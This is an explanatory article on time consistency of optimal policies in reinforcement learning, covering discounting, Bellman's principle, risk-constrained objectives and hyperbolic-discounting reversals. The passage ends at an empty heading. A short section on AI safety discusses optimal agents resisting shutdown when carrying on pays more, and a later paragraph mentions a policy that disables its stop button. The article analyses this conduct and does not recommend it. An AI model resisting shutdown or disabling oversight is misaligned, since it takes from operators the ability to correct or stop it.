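# Time consistency of optimal policies in reinforcement learning, and what breaks it

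## Markov decision processes, discounting and what time consistency means

A multi-step plan is time consistent if an agent that solves the problem again partway through finds no reason to depart from the plan. Economists have studied this property in consumers since the 1950s. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In this setting, the agent is the program and the plan is the behaviour that training produces.

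Suppose a courier robot carries a parcel from a depot to a junction, which takes one step. At the junction it can put the parcel in a locker, which earns 5 points and ends the job, or continue down a corridor and deliver the parcel one step later, which earns 8. At the depot, the robot's planning program compares the two options and chooses the corridor. At the junction, it compares them again. If it now chooses the locker, even though the corridor is open as expected and the rewards are unchanged, the robot is time-inconsistent. Whether this happens depends on how the program weighs a reward against the delay before receiving it.

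### The courier's task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the options available in that state. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives the standard specification, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a distribution of rewards, and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

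The courier's task can be drawn as five circles joined by arrows. A single arrow leaves the depot and forks, leading to "junction, corridor open" with probability 0.8 and to "junction, corridor blocked" with probability 0.2. Each junction has an arrow worth 5 points (the locker) to the last circle, "done". The open junction also has an arrow worth 0 points to "corridor", which has an arrow worth 8 points to "done". An episode is one trip from the depot to "done".

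A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. "Take the corridor if it is open and the locker if it is not" is a policy. The return is the weighted sum of rewards that the agent is trained to maximise in expectation, and in the standard setting the weights shrink by the factor γ at every step:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a locker delivery is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from the depot, because the points arrive on the second action. A corridor delivery is worth 0.81 × 8 = 6.48, because its points arrive on the third. The value function gives the expected return from a given state onward under a given policy. For the policy just described, it is 8 in the corridor, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 at the open junction, 5 at the blocked one, and 0.9 × (0.8 × 7.2 + 0.2 × 5), or about 6.08, at the depot. Always using the locker has a value of 4.5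 at the depot, so the conditional policy is better. It is also optimal in this small task, because no other policy has a higher value at the start. In the literature, an agent "prefers" one plan to another only in the sense that the plan has a higher expected return.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, interpret discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the agent dies at each step, where the agent cares about nothing after its death. They also note that discounting this way keeps the mathematics simple. Moghimi and colleagues mention that practitioners also discount because distant rewards are noisy, and giving them less weight makes learning more stable. A constant chance of dying makes the weights exact powers of γ, because the agent is still alive after t steps with probability γ^t. Noise in distant rewards only justifies weights that fall with distance,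 not this particular pattern. More generally, the discount function d(t) is the weight given to a reward t steps ahead, and exponential discounting is the special case d(t) = γ^t.

### The definition

A policy that is optimal from the first state is time-consistent if, at every later step and in every state the policy can reach by that step, the rest of the policy is optimal for a new problem starting from that state. The new problem has the same rewards, transition probabilities and discount function, but discounting restarts, so the next reward has weight d(0), the one after it d(1), and so on. Another plan may do equally well without violating time consistency.

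At the open junction, the exponential courier compares 5 for the locker with 7.2 for the corridor. At the depot, the values were 4.5 and 6.48. Moving to the junction divides both values by 0.9, which preserves their order. A general version of this argument proves that every exactly optimal policy in an MDP with exponential discounting is time-consistent.

Now suppose that only the discount function changes, to the hyperbolic function d(t) = 1/(1 + t). From the depot, the locker is worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the corridor 8/3 ≈ 2.67, so the robot plans to take the corridor. At the junction, the locker is worth 5 and the corridor 8/2 = 4, so the robot uses the locker instead, even though its plan already accounted for everything it has learned since.

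If the reward for handing over the parcel rises from 8 to 12, the same hyperbolic courier keeps to its plan (4 against 2.5 at the depot, 6 against 5 at the junction). Whether a plan reverses therefore depends on the task as well as the discount function. Lattimore and Hutter define time consistency as a property of the discounting alone, and require the optimal policies to coincide at all times in every possible environment. A discount function can fail this test even if an agent using it keeps to its plans in many actual tasks. They suspect this is true of game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead, where serious inconsistency "seems rare", though this is their impression rather than a measurement.

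The words "that it can bring about" are necessary. Suppose the depot has a back door to a yard, where the robot can pick up 1 point or nothing. The best policy never uses the door, so a policy that would choose nothing in the yard has the same return from the depot as one that would choose the point, and both are optimal from there. A policy that is optimal from the start may therefore act badly if somebody moves the robot to the yard. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample of this type, with a foolish action in a state that has probability zero, to a careless reading of the claim that every part of an optimal policy is optimal.

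Restarting the clock can affect which plan is chosen, and not everyone does it. In the framework of Moghimi and colleagues, a reward keeps the weight it had at the start of the episode. A hyperbolic courier therefore still compares 2.5 with 2.67 when it reaches the junction, takes the corridor, and counts as time-consistent. The economist Robert Strotz had already distinguished weights that depend on the delay from weights that depend on the date, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). The weight he gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on how far off the day is, or on its being his birthday. Only the first kind of weight changes as the day approaches. Under exponential discounting, both ways of keeping time always rank plans the same way, so the choice makes no difference in a standard MDP.

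### What it is easy to confuse with time consistency

If the courier finds the corridor blocked and uses the locker, it is still following its plan, because the plan had a branch for that case. Strotz asked his question about a person whose expectations turn out to be correct, and Lattimore and Hutter describe inconsistency as changing plans "despite receiving no new information". A time-consistent agent can change course at every step, as long as it is responding to what it observes in the way its policy laid down. But if something happens that the courier's model gave no probability, such as meeting a staircase missing from its map, the problem itself has changed, and the definition doesn't cover whether the courier should keep its old plan.

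Whether a plan is time consistent depends on what information its decisions can respond to. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, consider a manager who controls a stock of goods and computes a fixed list of decisions on the first day. If the model is exact, the list stays optimal. If the stock is disturbed along the way, solving the problem again on day two generally gives different decisions. A rule that chooses each decision from the current stock restores consistency. When they add a constraint on the probability of ending in certain states, a rule based only on the stock is no longer consistent, because the size of the stock doesn't carry enough information. Adding the probability distribution over stocks to the state solves this. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) similarly finds that enlarging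 the state makes the optimal policy consistent for an investor who trades off average gain against variance, a standard example of an inconsistent problem. Rules that map states to decisions help partly because they can be cut at any step, and what is left is already a legitimate plan for the problem that starts there, as *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) points out.

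A time-consistent policy need not take the same action at every step. A football team that defends a lead and attacks when it is behind may be following a single policy, and the best policy can depend on the step number as well as the state. Ignoring the step number can even cause inconsistency. In 2019 Fedus and colleagues brought hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, with a policy that did not depend on the time step. Moghimi and colleagues argue that the best policy for such an objective has to change over time, so a policy that cannot change violates time consistency even when the discount weights are fixed at the start. Their time-dependent version reached high returns faster in a simple environment, and they also report gains on Atari video games.

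Time consistency compares a single agent's plan at the start of an episode with its plan later in the same episode. Whether two training runs produce the same behaviour is a separate question, one of reproducibility. If the courier is trained twice from different random starting points, one copy may end up using the corridor and the other the locker, perhaps because the options tied or one run went badly. For the same reason, a policy that picks its actions by chance, and so behaves differently from one episode to the next, can be time consistent.

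### Samuelson, Strotz and Bellman

The discounted sum came into economics more or less as a by-product of Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937), which asked whether an observer could measure how much satisfaction a person gets from income. As Fievet (2021) reconstructs the procedure in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, Samuelson imagined somebody who receives a sum of money and spends it over a period while the unspent part earns interest. To infer satisfaction from the pattern of spending, he had to make satisfactions at different dates comparable, so he multiplied each by a factor that falls exponentially with time. He also noticed that the person would make the same decisions if he always discounted from the current moment instead of from the beginning, a property now called time consistency. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to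 assume that people maximise such a discounted sum.

Strotz focused on what happens when a consumer who has chosen the best plan for using up a fixed stock later reconsiders it. The discount function is measured from the present, so the best plan generally changes as time passes. Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate, which he called the harmony case, guarantees that the earlier and later plans agree. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a division of spending between them that looked right in 1956 still looks right a year later. Outside the harmony case, people who do not notice that their plans will change become spendthrifts. Those who do notice can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Strotz deliberately left out risk, and Lattimore and Hutter later extended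 the result to environments with chance in them, using the history-based models of reinforcement learning.

The mathematician Richard Bellman wanted to avoid searching the enormous space of possible decision sequences. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a 1953 lecture published in 1954, he observed that it is enough to know what to do now, given the current state. He based this on the principle of optimality, which is better known from his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. Under this principle, whatever the first state and decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results. This looks like a statement of time consistency, and *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* uses it as the definition. But Bellman introduced his processes as ones that maximise a function of the final state. They have no discounting, so there is no discounting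 from a moving present that might lead a consumer like Strotz's to change plans. The principle holds for objectives that can be separated into a part for now and a part for the rest, and this has to be checked for each objective.

### Why AI safety researchers care

AI safety researchers want agents to be corrigible, that is, willing to let their operators correct them, change their goals or shut them down. Most corrections come when a task is already under way. If training produces agents that hold to their plans, whatever made finishing the task the best option at the start still makes it the best option when the operator steps in, and the agent may be harder to redirect. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states formally that an optimal agent resists immediate shutdown whenever carrying on has the strictly higher expected return. This is close to a restatement of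 what "optimal" means, so its importance depends on how often carrying on does have the higher return. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that an agent must persist through setbacks to be useful for long projects, but that this persistence becomes dangerous if the agent treats a shutdown order as another obstacle. Time consistency alone does not imply that an agent will resist shutdown, since its plan may well include stopping when its operators tell it to.

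## Why an exactly optimal policy keeps to its plan

The courier kept to its plan under exponential discounting, but that example covers only one small task. The proof for every MDP uses the fact that if part of a plan can be replaced with something better, the whole plan was not optimal.

### The Bellman equation and the replacement argument

Suppose an agent begins a task by waiting one step. It can then take a reward of 2 and stop, or wait one more step and take 3. With γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the start and the second is worth 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, so the agent plans to wait twice. One step later, the options are worth 2 and 2.7. The second is still worth 1.35 times as much as the first, so the ranking holds.

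The Bellman equation expresses the same fact for any MDP. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. Then

V*(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V*(s′)] }

where r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states according to their probabilities. In the waiting task one solves it from the end. After two waits V* is 3. After one wait it is the larger of 2 and 0.9 × 3, which is 2.7. At the start it is 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. To work out the best plan from the start, the agent first had to work out the best plan from one step later, and it used that plan unchanged.

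In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) call the idea behind Bellman's principle of optimality "almost fundamentally axiomatic" in the theory of MDPs. They also quote the textbook author Eric Denardo's warning that the word "principle" is misleading because the property follows from more primitive things. Here, it follows from a replacement argument.

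1. Let π be a policy with the highest expected return from the start, and let s be a state that π reaches at step t with probability p greater than zero.
2. Suppose that another way of continuing from s, call it σ, has an expected return from s that is higher by some amount g.
3. Build a new policy. It follows π until step t. If the state at step t is s, it switches to σ for the rest of the episode, and otherwise it stays with π.
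4. The new policy matches π before step t, and in every episode that does not pass through s at step t. In the episodes that do, it earns g more on average, counted from s. Counted from the start, the gain is p · γ^t · g.
5. That number is positive, so π did not have the highest expected return after all. The better continuation σ can't exist.

Suppose the courier had planned to use the locker at every junction. One step into the episode, it finds the corridor open with probability 0.8, and the corridor is then worth 7.2, compared with 5 for the locker. Changing the plan to take the corridor when it is open raises the plan's value at the depot by 0.8 × 0.9 × 2.2, or about 1.58, from 4.5 to 6.08.

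The switch in step 3 must not affect any other branch of the plan. Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, use the same construction for a much wider class of objectives. They meet this requirement by including in each state the history of the states before it, so only one state at step t can lead to any given later state.

In their earlier paper, *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura (2012) point out that time consistency allows a program to find the best policy for each of tomorrow's states first and then use those policies to choose today's action. Without it, those policies may not be part of the best plan made today.

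### Any fixed score for the whole episode

The replacement argument hardly uses discounting. Let U be any function that gives a number to a complete episode. It could be a sum of rewards, the largest single reward, or 1 if the agent visits every room and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises the expected value of U and remembers everything, so its choice at step t can depend on the whole history h of states, actions and rewards so far. The law of total expectation then splits the objective by history:

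E[U] = Σ over h of P(h) · E[U | h]

Here P(h) is the probability of the history h, and E[U | h] is the average of U over the episodes that begin with h. The agent's actions after h affect neither P(h) nor the terms for other histories, so a continuation that raises E[U | h] by g raises E[U] by P(h) · g. A plan that maximises E[U] from the start therefore also maximises E[U | h] after every history it can produce, and re-optimising partway through cannot improve on it.

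An agent may need to remember its past rewards to follow an optimal plan. Suppose it wins a game if it ends with at least 10 points. Its first step brings 6 points with probability 0.3 and 2 points with probability 0.7. It then chooses between a safe 4 points and a gamble that pays 8 or nothing with equal chances. With 6 points, the safe choice wins for certain and the gamble wins half the time. With 2 points, the safe choice can't win and the gamble still wins half the time. The best plan from the start is to play safe with 6 and gamble with 2, which wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. After the first step, the best choice is still the one in the plan. But the utility U, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, isn't a discounted sum of points, and the best action depends on the first reward. Osogami and Morimura use the same kind of objective, the probability of passing a target,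 as an example where the state has to include what the agent has already earned.

The hyperbolic courier also kept to its plan in the framework of Moghimi and colleagues because weights attached to dates define one fixed U. If the weights are instead counted from the current step, the agent maximises a slightly different function at each step, and the theorem no longer applies.

Remembering the full history can take a lot of memory, since the number of possible histories grows with the length of the episode. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) studies how much of the history an agent has to keep. He merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if any given continuation is equally good after both, and if this remains true after one more step. The merged histories give the smallest memory that still lets the agent evaluate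 plans step by step. In the target game, that memory is the current score, because how the agent reached 6 points, for example, doesn't affect what follows.

### What exponential discounting adds

With exponential discounting, the return of an episode splits at any step t into two parts:

return = (rewards before t, with their weights) + γ^t · (return from t onward)

By step t, the rewards already received are a constant, so they don't affect which continuation is best. Neither does the positive factor γ^t multiplying the future return. In an MDP, the past also doesn't affect what comes next, given the current state, so the best action depends only on that state and not on the history or the time step.

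Under weaker assumptions, an agent can discard less of its history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) defines a policy as a mapping from the whole history of observations to actions, and notes that the agent needs only the current state and the step number when it observes the state fully and the value separates over time. With exponential discounting, it doesn't need the step number either, provided that the task has no fixed deadline or the state includes the time remaining. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a more abstract version, in which a single memoryless policy is optimal from all states at once if preferences over what comes next don't depend on what came before and every policy has a well-defined value.

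### The assumptions

Each assumption of the wider result supports a particular step of the replacement argument.

- The objective stays fixed. The agent has to judge σ against π by the function it used at the start. Its probabilities also have to be the original ones, updated on what it has observed. Discounting that restarts at each step breaks this assumption, and so does a change in the reward function partway through.
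- The agent remembers everything it has observed. The new policy in step 3 has to recognise that it is at s. Suppose the agent in the target game can't see its score. It has to make the same choice with 6 points as with 2, and gambling wins half the time while playing safe wins 30% of the time, so it plans to gamble. If it happens to have 6 points, the plan is wrong from that point on, because playing safe would win for certain.
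- Every policy is available. Even with a perfect memory, the agent can be limited to a family of policies that excludes the spliced one. If a neural network is too small to act differently in two situations, improving its behaviour in one may worsen it in the other, and the best compromise from the start need not be the best choice in either.
- The optimisation is exact. The argument rules out every positive gain, however small, but a good approximation only rules out large ones. If a policy's expected return is within δ of the best, it can still fall short at s by up to δ / (p · γ^t). With γ = 0.9, a policy that is 0.01 below the optimum can be 28 points worse than it should be in a state that it reaches after ten steps in one episode out of a thousand.
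- The objective is an expectation. Only then does it split into separate terms for separate histories, so that an improvement in one branch is an improvement overall.

### Objectives that are not expectations

People who worry about rare disasters often want an agent to do more than maximise an average. In an example from Osogami and Morimura, a traveller goes from A to C through either B or B′ and wants to minimise tail risk, here the average travel time over the worst fifth of cases. B and B′ are each 10 minutes from A. From B′, the traveller can take a direct road to C or a detour through B. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out which on reaching B or B′.

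| Plan made at A | Minutes in normal traffic | Minutes in busy traffic | Average | Average of worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 60 | 120 | 72.0 | 120 |
| To B′, then always direct | 70 | 80, or 160 one time in five | 75.2 | 96 |
| To B′, then always the detour | 65 | 125 | 77.0 | 125 |
| To B′, detour if normal, direct if busy | 65 | 80, or 160 one time in five | 71.2 | 96 |
| To B′, direct if normal, detour if busy | 70 | 125 | 81.0 | 125 |

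Two plans tie for the best tail risk at 96 minutes, and both go to B′ and take the direct road if traffic is busy. But a traveller who reaches B′, learns that traffic is busy, and applies the same criterion to the rest of the trip will choose the detour. The direct road takes 70 minutes, or 150 one time in five, so its worst fifth is 150, while the detour always takes 115. The detour is also better in normal traffic, at 55 minutes against 60. A traveller who re-plans therefore always goes from A to B′ to B to C, which takes five minutes longer than going straight to B, whatever the traffic.

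The replacement argument fails because the worst fifth of cases at A is not the same as the worst fifth at B′. At A, it consists of all the busy days, so the occasional 160-minute trip is averaged with many 80-minute trips. At B′ on a busy day, it consists only of the 160-minute trips. Switching to the detour on busy days therefore lowers the tail risk at B′ by 35 minutes but raises it at A from 96 to 125 minutes.

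Constraints cause the same problem even when the agent optimises an ordinary average. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, describe an agent that minimises its expected cost while keeping the variance of the total below a limit. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal chances. If the agent then chooses a cost of 10 in either case, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is lower than that, the best plan is to choose 20 after a first-stage cost of 0, and 10 after a first-stage cost of 10, so that the total is always 20. The extra 10 serves only to reduce the variance. Once the first stage has cost 0, no uncertainty remains, so an agent that solves the problem again chooses 10 instead of 20.

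The standard counterexample comes from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and Chong and colleagues restate it with numbers. From the start, the process goes with probability 0.5 into a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between action a, which leads to $10 a step, and action b, which leads to $20 a step and 10% of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From the start, b would give 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the agent has to plan on a. At y, however, b gives only 10% and pays twice as much, so an agent that chose again there would switch to b. This happens even though both the reward and the constraint are expectations, because maximising one subject to a limit on the other differs from maximising the expectation of a single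 fixed score.

Chong and colleagues observe that if one can find a suitable penalty for time spent in bad states and subtract it from the reward, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one, and its optimal policy satisfies Bellman's equation at every state it reaches. They add that solving the constrained problem again at y can change the penalty, which reverses the decision.

Researchers have two main replies to such cases, and each gives up something different. One is to define the objective recursively, so that the traveller applies the risk measure one step at a time, starting from the end, instead of to the whole trip at once. At B′ the best remaining time is then 55 in normal traffic and 115 in busy traffic, so the route from A through B′ is valued at 10 + 115 = 125, and the route through B at 10 + 110 = 120. The traveller goes straight to B and has no reason to reconsider. Osogami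 and Morimura's list of safe objectives includes the expectation, the entropic risk measure (a logarithm of the expected exponential of the cost, so optimizing it amounts to optimizing an expectation) and a large class of these step-by-step measures. One member of that class mixes tail risk with the average, because a measure based only on the worst cases gives the agent no reason to save time on an ordinary day.

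The recursive objective makes the traveller's plan consistent, but it is more cautious than the original objective. Applying "the worst fifth" at two successive steps can amount to looking at only the worst fifth of a worst fifth, which is 4% of trips. Measured by the original objective, the new plan has a tail risk of 120 minutes, when the traveller could have had 96.

The other solution keeps the objective and adds to the state. Chow and Pavone attach to each state a "risk-to-go", the remaining allowance of risk, and recover a Bellman equation over pairs of state and allowance. Carpentier and colleagues used the same kind of enlarged state for the manager's stock. In Haviv's example, the bad region uses more than its share of the 12.5%, so the agent arrives at y with an allowance of only 5%, and a is the right choice there after all.

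Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would accept this. At y the agent knows that it will never enter the bad region, yet that region is the only reason it can't choose b. They add an example in which the allowance seems to permit too much instead of too little. A person wants the expected share of time spent broke to stay below 30%, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below one in eleven, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because such an unlikely ruin hardly affects the expected share. Haviv preferred to require that the constraint hold in every possible run, which restores Bellman's principle. But in his own example this leaves no permissible policy, since half of all runs enter the bad region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues propose imposing limits only on what a decision can influence. The agent then chooses b, both in its plan and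 on arrival.

An allowance makes the agent keep a commitment that it would drop if it started afresh. Philosophers and economists call such an agent resolute because it follows the plan that was best at the start, even if it would later prefer another. Whether this is better than re-planning depends on whether outcomes that can no longer happen should count, which mathematics doesn't settle.

### What the guarantee leaves open

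The guarantee covers only the states that the policy reaches, as in the example of the courier in the yard. In the replacement argument, p is zero for any other state, so a better continuation there adds nothing to the return from the start. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an optimal policy must be best from every state. Solving the Bellman equation in every state produces such a policy, but a training process that scores only the return from the start gives both kinds of optimal policy the same score. If an operator never interrupts the agent during training, the states that follow an interruption have probability zero, and optimality from the start does not determine what the agent does in them. A little randomness in the environment or in the agent's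 actions can make every state reachable, but bad behaviour in a rare state still lowers the return only in proportion to that state's small probability.

Skalse and Abate note that the highest achievable value of each action is unique even when several policies achieve it. An agent that chooses at random among equally good actions may therefore leave its original plan, but it loses nothing by doing so when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. With γ = 1 and no deadline, it can lose reward. For example, an agent that can take a reward of 1 now or at any later time is indifferent at each step, and if it always waits, it never gets the reward.

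A larger gap is that an agent's time consistency is little evidence of what it is optimising. Any policy that chooses one action in each state is optimal for a reward function that gives 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all others, so it is time-consistent under that reward. This holds both for a policy that stops when its operators ask and for one that disables the stop button. Time consistency is therefore informative only when combined with some knowledge of the reward.

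### Deriving the return from consistency

One can also start from consistency and ask what form the return must then take. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this with seven axioms about preferences between pairs of a state and a policy to follow from it. The paper assumes that these preferences do not depend on the date or on the past. Four of the axioms are the usual ones of expected utility theory. Another makes the agent indifferent between policies that produce identical behaviour. The dynamic consistency axiom requires the agent to rank two continuations the same way before and after it takes an action. The last axiom requires, roughly, that what the agent does after step n matter less and less as n grows.

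Now fix a state and an action. Before acting, the agent has a utility for each possible continuation, and after acting it has another. By the consistency axiom, both rank the continuations identically. Two expected-utility scales that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So the utility before the action has to be a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected utility after it:

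U(s, a, then π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π)]

The constant R acts as the reward and the multiple Γ as the discount factor. This is nearly Bellman's equation for a given policy, except that the axioms don't require Γ to be the same in every state. Γ can even exceed 1 in some states, as long as the far future is eventually discounted. Strotz's result is consistent with this because it concerned weights that depend only on the delay.

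The paper's example is a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can drop down one level at a time and can't climb back. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. One set of values that fits the axioms gives the high path a reward of 25 a step with a discount factor of 0.5, the middle path a reward of 0 with a factor of 0.875, and the low path a reward of 10 with a factor of 0.9. No MDP with these three states and a single fixed γ reproduces the utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the walker's other options give a utility of −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses their order.

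The consistency axiom applies only before and after the agent's own action, so it does not require the preferred continuation to be better in every state that chance might produce. The replacement argument partly makes up for this. Since Γ is positive and the equation averages over next states, a better continuation in any one reachable state raises the total. Under Haskell's version of the axiom, which covers chance directly, a plan that is at least as good as another after every possible next state must be at least as good now. He does not require the agent to average over outcomes, but with some further conditions he still obtains a recursive form, in which the value now depends on present consumption and a summary of the value next period. Consistency seems to force the recursive form, and the separate axioms of expected utility make the summary an average.

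*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* also proves that a fixed discount factor is less restrictive than the cliff example suggests, at least for a perfect agent. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function makes that policy optimal with the correct optimal values. The walker's optimal policy is to drop to the low path as quickly as possible, and this is also optimal in the MDP with γ = 0.9. The MDP is wrong only about the inferior options. If the walker can't take the low path and must choose between the other two, the MDP ranks the middle path, which is worth 0, above the high path, which is worth 50.

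## Discount functions other than the exponential

Uneven discounting is not enough to cause inconsistency. The hyperbolic courier revised its plan, but the walker on the cliff had no reason to, even though it applied a different discount factor on each path.

### Consistent weights are rescaled copies of the first ones

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out exactly which weights cause it. They let the agent use a new list of weights at every step, since people, for example, tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. Write w(k, t) for the weight that the agent, deciding at step k, gives to a reward arriving at step t. The discounting is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is a rescaled copy of the first. That is, for every k there is a positive number α_k such that

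w(k, t) = α_k · w(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

If the discount weights an agent later applies to the remaining rewards are a rescaled copy of the weights it first gave them, its preferences are time consistent, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans.

For the other direction, suppose that the discounting is consistent in every environment, and look at very simple environments.

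1. Pick two dates t₁ and t₂, both at or after step k. At step k the agent chooses between a reward r₁ at t₁ and a reward r₂ at t₂, and nothing else happens.
2. Set the sizes so that the agent is indifferent when it judges from step 1, which means r₁ · w(1, t₁) = r₂ · w(1, t₂).
3. Suppose that at step k it strictly prefers r₁. Raise r₂ by an amount too small to change that. Judged from step 1, r₂ is now strictly better, and at step k the agent still takes r₁. This is a reversal, which contradicts consistency. The same argument works if it strictly prefers r₂.
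4. So the agent is indifferent at step k too, and the ratio of the two weights is the same at step k as it was at step 1.
5. This holds for every pair of dates, so a single factor α_k links the two lists.

Hyperbolic weights fail this test in a way that resembles human choices. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. With the weights 1/(1 + t), where t is in days, the $110 is at first worth 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 ≈ 3.23. Thirty days later, they are worth 55 and 100. The ratio of the later day's weight to the earlier day's has fallen from 31/32 to 1/2, whereas rescaling the weights would have left it unchanged.

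An agent can become more patient with age and still be time-consistent. Suppose it discounts by 0.5 a step up to step 10 and by 0.99 a step after that, and that it already uses both factors when it plans at step 1. Then a reward at step 21 counts 0.99 times as much as one at step 20, whether the agent evaluates them at step 1 or at step 20. Its plans can become time-inconsistent if it instead applies 0.5 to its whole future when young and switches to 0.99 when old.

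Strotz's theorem is the special case in which weights depend only on the delay, so that w(k, t) = d(t − k). Comparing the lists at steps 1 and 2 gives d(t − 2) = α₂ · d(t − 1) for all t ≥ 2. Writing n for t − 2, this becomes

d(n + 1) = d(n) / α₂ for every n ≥ 0.

Each extra step of delay divides the weight by the same number, α₂, so d(n) = d(0) · γⁿ with γ = 1/α₂. This is exponential discounting. It includes the case γ = 1, where the agent doesn't discount and the task has to end.

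If the weights can depend on the date, many more schemes are time-consistent. Any list of weights chosen at step 1 gives a consistent scheme if the agent keeps using it, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that every consistent scheme has this form, up to rescaling. The hyperbolic courier whose clock never restarts is an example.

### A deadline and a moving window

An agent that "looks a limited distance ahead" can have either a fixed end date or a moving window. With a fixed end date, the agent gives weight 1 to every reward up to some step m and 0 to everything later. These weights never change, so the agent is consistent, but someone has to know m in advance. With a moving window, the agent gives weight 1 to the next H rewards counted from now. If H = 5, a reward at step 8 has weight 0 at step 1 and weight 1 at step 4. No rescaling turns 0 into 1, so the weights are inconsistent.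 The two agents may have identical weights at step 1, so an observer could not tell them apart from their first plans alone.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent that maximises reward over a moving window of two steps never collects any. At each step it can collect a reward, after which there are no more, or wait and receive nothing that step. The reward available is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, always increasing. At step 1 the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step, and waits again. It keeps waiting forever, although each decision is optimal for the window at that step.

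Suppose cashing in at step n gives a reward of n/(n + 1). An agent with γ = 0.9 waits twice and collects 3/4. Discounted to step 1, cashing in at once is worth 0.5, waiting once 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, waiting twice 0.81 × 3/4 ≈ 0.608, and waiting three times about 0.583. An undiscounted agent with a fixed end at step 10 waits until step 10 and collects 10/11.

A window of one step is a borderline case. The agent considers only the immediate reward, so it has no preferences about later steps and no plan to abandon. In this task it takes the reward of 1/2 immediately. It still fails Lattimore and Hutter's test, because all plans with the same first reward tie at step 1 and most of them are suboptimal at step 2.

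### A gym membership

In the postponement example, the agent repeats its mistake forever. Skalse and Abate give a smaller example in which the agent makes the mistake once. The agent can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 one step later. The agent weights a reward t steps away by d(t) = 1/(1 + t).

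At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Buying it and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the agent goes home.

Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30γ, which is positive when γ is above 8/15, or about 0.533. Before buying, the agent values exercising at γ(−16 + 30γ), which is positive under the same condition. Buying adds the membership's cost of 1, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ², which is positive only when γ is above about 0.59. An agent with γ = 0.55 would not buy a membership but would use one it received as a gift, and neither judgment would change with time.

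The hyperbolic agent behaves as though its γ depended on how far off the choice is. It prefers to exercise when the discount weight of the benefit, divided by that of the effort one step earlier, exceeds the threshold of 8/15. This ratio is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3 at the start but 1/2 at the gym, so the agent plans to exercise and then decides against it.

A milder or steeper discount curve gets rid of the problem in this task. With d(t) = 1/(1 + κt), the agent buys the membership and exercises if κ is below 0.875, and doesn't buy it if κ is above about 1.59. Between those values, it buys a membership that it won't use.

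### Resolute, naïve and sophisticated policies

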